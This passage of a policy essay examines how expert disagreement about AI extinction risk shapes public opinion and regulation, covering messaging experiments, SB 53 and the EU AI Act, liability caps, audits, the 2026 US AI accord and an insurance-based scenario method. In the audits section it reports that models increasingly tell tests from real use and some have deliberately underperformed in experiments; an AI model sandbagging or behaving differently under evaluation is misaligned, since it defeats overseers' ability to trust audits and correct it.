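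No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling a random group of people that AI experts disagree changes their support for regulation. The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close, since it separately measures how risky and how unpredictable people consider AI. But people can find AI unpredictable without knowing anything about the experts.

Any prediction is therefore an inference from research on other subjects. Aklin and Urpelainen's result suggests that hearing about the dispute would reduce support for regulating AI. But the result may not apply to AI, because environmental dissent is usually about whether a problem is real, and people who decide that it may not be real see no need for a policy. The dispute about AI includes respected scientists who think it could kill everyone, and some people would take the dispute itself as a reason for caution.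 Smithson's results suggest that disagreement about AI's benefits might put people off more than disagreement about its dangers. A good experiment would tell different groups that experts agree, are vague or conflict, and would vary whether the subject was a gain or a loss.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some experts object to publicising the dispute about extinction at all. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that publicity could draw attention away from harms such as surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions. They consider extinction possible but very unlikely, and accept that some research on it is worthwhile. Their best point is that attention is limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and funders cannot pay for everything.

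Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a comparison group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years or how much they would matter.

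Headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

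In the second experiment, however, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with 4,800 new participants and found a change of +0.11, indistinguishable from zero. This is a good reason to treat the earlier drop as a fluke.

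These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make individuals care less about present harms, at least in the first few minutes. They do not test the argument about limited attention, because a participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, while a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the results do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

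*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. It offers a simpler explanation, that the release of ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction. Even if institutions had neglected present harms, that would not show that talk of extinction was the cause.

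Talking about extinction may not move people to act, which gives campaigners a different reason to do it less. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. They work in advocacy, policy and communications, so they were looking for messages that mobilise the public, which is a different goal from giving people an accurate picture of what experts think.

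### Stating a disagreement accurately

People trust vague experts more than conflicting ones, so communicators who want to be believed may be tempted to hide conflict by saying that experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe "between 0.12 and 20 per cent". Those figures are the medians of the two groups in the 2023 project, and hardly anyone in either group would have given that range as their own view. "Experts warn of a 20 per cent risk" leaves out the sceptics, and "experts are evenly split" would rest on an invented head count.

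An accurate version takes a few more words:

In 2023, researchers asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics how likely it was to cause human extinction, or a similarly lasting collapse, by 2100. The median answer was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. The researchers picked people who disagreed, so the study does not measure how many experts hold each view. Most people in both groups expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work by 2100.

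Quoting one expert from each side can make it harder for people to see how much experts agree, even when they are also told how many experts hold each view. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how a panel of economists had voted on various questions. Some participants also read a comment from an economist on each side. They were worse than those who saw only the votes at telling questions on which nearly all the economists agreed from questions on which the economists were divided.

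Communicators probably worry too much about admitting ordinary uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, and reported in 2020 that adding a numerical range to a figure reduced trust only slightly. Vague verbal warnings that a figure was uncertain reduced trust more.

Conflict between experts is harder to present, because readers may conclude that somebody is incompetent or lying. In their third experiment, Zhu and colleagues found that conflicting information put people off less when it no longer made the sources seem less credible. Explaining why competent people disagree about AI might achieve this. If readers learn that the sceptics expect the world to change slowly, while the worried experts think survival depends on many things going right, they have less reason to suspect either group of hiding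 something. The communicator should still mention who pays the experts, since some readers will remember that tobacco companies paid scientists.

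## How governments act without expert consensus

Governments have to choose a policy on advanced AI before experts agree, because leaving developers alone is also a choice. AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and major laws usually take years to draft and apply. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this an *evidence dilemma*. An earlier report in the series, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), often took no confident position because scientific consensus on the risks was "still being forged".

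Failing to prevent extinction would be a permanent mistake. A parliament can repeal a useless rule, though it cannot bring back people who died waiting for a medicine that the rule delayed. This difference is a reason to act early, but only if early action reduces the danger, and the evidence for that may be as weak as the evidence for the danger.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two approaches that might ease the dilemma. One requires particular safeguards when new evidence of a risk emerges, and the other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. They differ most when the evidence is inconclusive, because only the first then lets the developer go ahead. In 2025 several companies took a middle course, releasing new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological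 weapons.

### Three conclusions from the same disagreement

A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The ban would stay in place while experts disagreed. The disagreement could last indefinitely, since eight weeks of debate in the 2023 forecasting project barely changed the views of either the sceptics or the concerned participants.

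Others want to gather evidence first. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and hire independent auditors every year. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report cites the evidence dilemma and treats disagreement among experts as a sign of "fundamental uncertainty about the trajectory of AI". In a 2025 paper, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that calls for more evidence can become an excuse for delay, especially when companies hold much of the evidence. They argued that the first rules should therefore make companies produce and share evidence.

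A third group would leave developers largely alone. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". If nobody knows what will go wrong, early rules may well target the wrong thing and still delay the benefits. The administration has kept to this view. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

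We cannot tell which of these groups is right from the fact that experts disagree. Each group starts from a different view of what to do by default under uncertainty, depending on how it weighs a lost benefit against an irreversible loss.

### Legal thresholds

A law needs a definition that a company can apply, so legislators often replace an open-ended risk with something people can count. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act both do this.

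| | California's SB 53 | The EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Harm | One incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage | Significant effects on the EU market, through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, that can spread at scale |
| Computation used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
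| Largest fine for a model's developer | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's definition also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material." The risk must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

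The 50-person threshold has no upper limit, so an accident that kills 51 people and one that kills eight billion fall into the same legal category, though the second is about 160 million times as large. Having a single category makes the law usable, because a company can ask whether its model might kill more than 50 people without first settling how many future lives count. But the category doesn't help anyone decide how much more to spend on preventing the larger disaster. It also leaves out harm that builds up gradually. A thousand separate incidents that each killed 40 people, with no other injuries, would cause 40,000 deaths without any of them exceeding the threshold.

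The EU's definition has no death toll, so in practice regulators rely heavily on the computation threshold. They presume that a model above it has the capabilities that create systemic risk, although the company can argue otherwise and the European Commission can designate smaller models. The Commission can check whether a model exceeds the threshold before anyone is hurt. However, the threshold measures how much computation went into training, not how dangerous the resulting model is. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which does not count towards a training threshold.

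Touzet and colleagues suggest a more direct method, in which developers estimate the probability and size of each harm, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare them with a limit set in advance. They found that five sectors, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, all combine such estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. AI developers cannot yet offer comparable guarantees, because nobody understands well enough how their systems work internally. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of limit to policymakers, who would still have to agree on how much risk of losing everything is tolerable.

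### Liability caps and public backstops

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a study of what a severe reactor accident could do. Its worst case was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Estimates of the chance of a major accident ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor each year. Insurers would not cover a loss of that size, and companies would not build reactors without insurance.

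Congress responded the same year with the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers would pay the first $60 million of damage to the public and the government the next $500 million, and nobody would be liable for more. The total of $560 million was 8 per cent of the property damage in the worst case. The cap made the risk insurable by limiting what insurers and reactor owners could lose, but victims would have borne any damage above it unless Congress chose to help them.

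The present version relies on the industry instead of the Treasury. Each site carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all reactor owners contribute to a fund that brings the total to roughly $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at nearly $190 billion.

After the attacks of September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Congress responded with a public backstop, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover again and committed the government to sharing the largest losses. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion a year in the relevant premiums and an attack costs it $1.2 billion. Under the current rules, it pays a deductible of 20 per cent of its premiums, or $200 million. The government pays 80 per cent of the remaining $1 billion, leaving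 the insurer to pay $400 million in total. If insured losses across the country exceed $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay the excess.

A similar scheme for AI would help businesses buy insurance against large but countable losses, but it could also weaken their reasons to be careful. Even without a legal cap, a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could spend $1 billion to reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society, but it saves the company only $100 million in expected losses. A legal cap below $100 billion would reduce that saving further.

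Lawmakers can narrow it by making premiums depend on safety, if insurers can tell safe developers from dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues doubt that ordinary liability law is ready for the task, because AI harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice and because developers, application builders and users share responsibility. Liability law also could not work after an extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

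### Audits, reports and pauses

Companies know things about their models that governments do not, such as the contents of the training data, the safety problems that arose and the results of internal tests. Audits and reporting rules reduce this gap. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for these reports. SB 53 left out the compulsory yearly audit that was in SB 1047.

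An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but not whether those procedures would control a much more capable system, which is an unresolved scientific question. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. A clean audit of an AI company is therefore weaker evidence than a clean audit of a bank's accounts. An audit may still reveal a failure early enough for people to fix it, which makes some losses smaller but does not limit how large losses could be.

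A *moratorium*, or temporary ban, gives people more time to decide how to handle a risk. The biologists who met at Asilomar used their pause to agree on precautions. In March 2023, signatories of an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory announced such a pause. Six months would also have been too short to pass most legislation. A pause is most likely to reduce an open-ended risk if people know beforehand what they need to learn during it and can verify that everyone has stopped.

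Legislators can also pause rules. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, regardless of what researchers discovered in that time. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

### The position in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest enforcement powers of the governments discussed here. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order restrictions or withdrawals, and impose fines.

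The United States government relies on voluntary commitments. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) links this to concern about cybersecurity. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

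1. internal controls on models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computer systems;
2. an internal team to check that the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board to oversee the auditors' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, and no detailed standards for the auditors to apply.

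The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first board committee meetings by then. They are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must have standards to audit. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February.

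Some of the companies have themselves called for a slower pace. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

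In September the presidents of the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The White House said a new dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were setting up a direct line to warn each other of serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to share methods for testing models before release. A warning could help the other country contain an accident that spreads across borders, but it does not limit what either country builds.

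The United States and China remain far apart on broader rules. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

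### The "dark speculation" proposal

Most of these instruments work better if someone can say what might go wrong. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the possible disasters from advanced AI are unknown, which is a deeper problem than not knowing their probabilities. They propose identifying more possible disasters by combining storytelling with insurance.

Their model is an exercise in the US terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. In one, a car bomb in central Atlanta releases radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about ten kilometres to the north-east. Carpenter and colleagues would adapt this for AI in repeated rounds:

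1. One group writes a detailed account of a disaster that has not happened, including the points at which someone could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such a disaster would occur and how much it would cost.
3. Analysts combine these estimates with those for disasters that have happened, publish the results and begin again with a new account.

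Suppose underwriters expect a certain type of disaster to happen once every 50 years and cost $10 billion each time. This disaster adds $200 million to the expected yearly loss. If an analyst had only a 30 per cent chance of thinking of it without the exercise, their estimate would leave out $140 million on average.

The accounts may be useful even if the figures are poor. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a cheap nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then use. Tracing the plot backwards suggests ways to stop it, such as monitoring suspicious requests to AI systems and checking laboratory supplies. Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters should also help, because an underwriter can give a frightening story a very low probability.

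The terrorism exercise is a limited precedent because insurers mainly estimate the size of the loss, not its probability. They also know the value of the property they insure in Atlanta and can draw on evidence about explosives. They have no comparable information about an AI system that escapes human control. Carpenter and colleagues accept that nobody can check estimates of imagined disasters against reality, but they assume in their model that the errors average out to zero. Experts can all err in the same direction, as the energy experts did when they overestimated the future price of solar power.

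A detailed scenario also covers only a small share of the possible attacks. If an attack were equally likely in any of 100 cities on any day of the year, a scenario that named the city and date would cover only 1 in 36,500 of the possibilities. Underwriters have to price the whole class of similar attacks without counting the same attack in two classes.

For an unbounded risk, the model's most important assumptions are that the expected loss is finite and that decision-makers care only about averages. Weitzman's argument was about what happens when the expected loss is not finite. Carpenter and colleagues sensibly warn that an imagined end of the world should not automatically lead to the strictest regulation, but their method gives no value for such an outcome. They also leave out the benefits of AI, so the model cannot be used to judge whether a risk is worth taking.

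They also acknowledge that one disaster can set off others, that writers may keep imagining familiar dangers, and that terrorists or a hostile AI system could learn from the published accounts. Keeping some accounts secret would reduce the last danger but make those accounts harder to share and check.

The proposal still seems worth trying for disasters with countable victims, since a few rounds would cost little compared with the losses involved. It could help insurers set prices and governments find cheap defences. For extinction, it could describe how the disaster might happen but could not provide the missing upper limit on losses.

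### Disagreement, competition and lobbying

Politicians often cite uncertainty to explain why they have not regulated AI, but they may have other reasons. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two sets of obstacles: gaps in science and in access to information, which create the evidence dilemma, and market failures and poor coordination, which would persist even if the evidence were clear. Measuring how much the disagreement mattered would require knowing what governments would have done if experts had agreed.

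California offers some of the clearest evidence that uncertainty affected policy. Governor Newsom vetoed one bill, asked for expert advice, and a year later signed another that focused on disclosure, which a government short of evidence might be expected to want. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the first bill, and the veto does not show whether concern about weak evidence or about the state's largest industry was decisive.

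Competition seems to matter even when people agree about the danger. Amodei and Altman both said that the industry should slow down, yet acting separately, they let evaluators in instead. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Governments reason similarly. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, in the same week that his government tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Better evidence of danger might strengthen that argument, because a country that feared AI would also worry about a rival taking the lead.

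The agreement on military decisions shows that rivals can accept a limit before experts agree on how dangerous AI is. This limit may have been easy to accept because neither side wanted to let a machine make such decisions anyway.

The effect of lobbying is harder to judge. In 2025 technology investors and executives announced a political fund of more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. The fund is not evidence that they got the policies they wanted, and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote went against many in the industry. The September accord has no penalties, which suits the companies that signed it. It also suits the administration, which had opposed heavy regulation since its first weeks in office, so the accord might have looked the same without lobbying.

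Older cases suggest that governments can act without scientific consensus and that consensus does not guarantee action. Scientists have broadly agreed for decades that people are warming the planet, but emissions have continued to rise. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer in September 1987, two weeks before scientists announced the strongest evidence that industrial chemicals were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont, the largest producer of those chemicals, had announced its support for international limits the year before. These cases make it doubtful that agreement among AI experts would be enough to produce strict rules, though two examples cannot show how much difference it would make. The tobacco companies' motives became clear only after lawsuits made their files public, and the public has no comparable records of how governments and AI companies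 reached their decisions in 2026.
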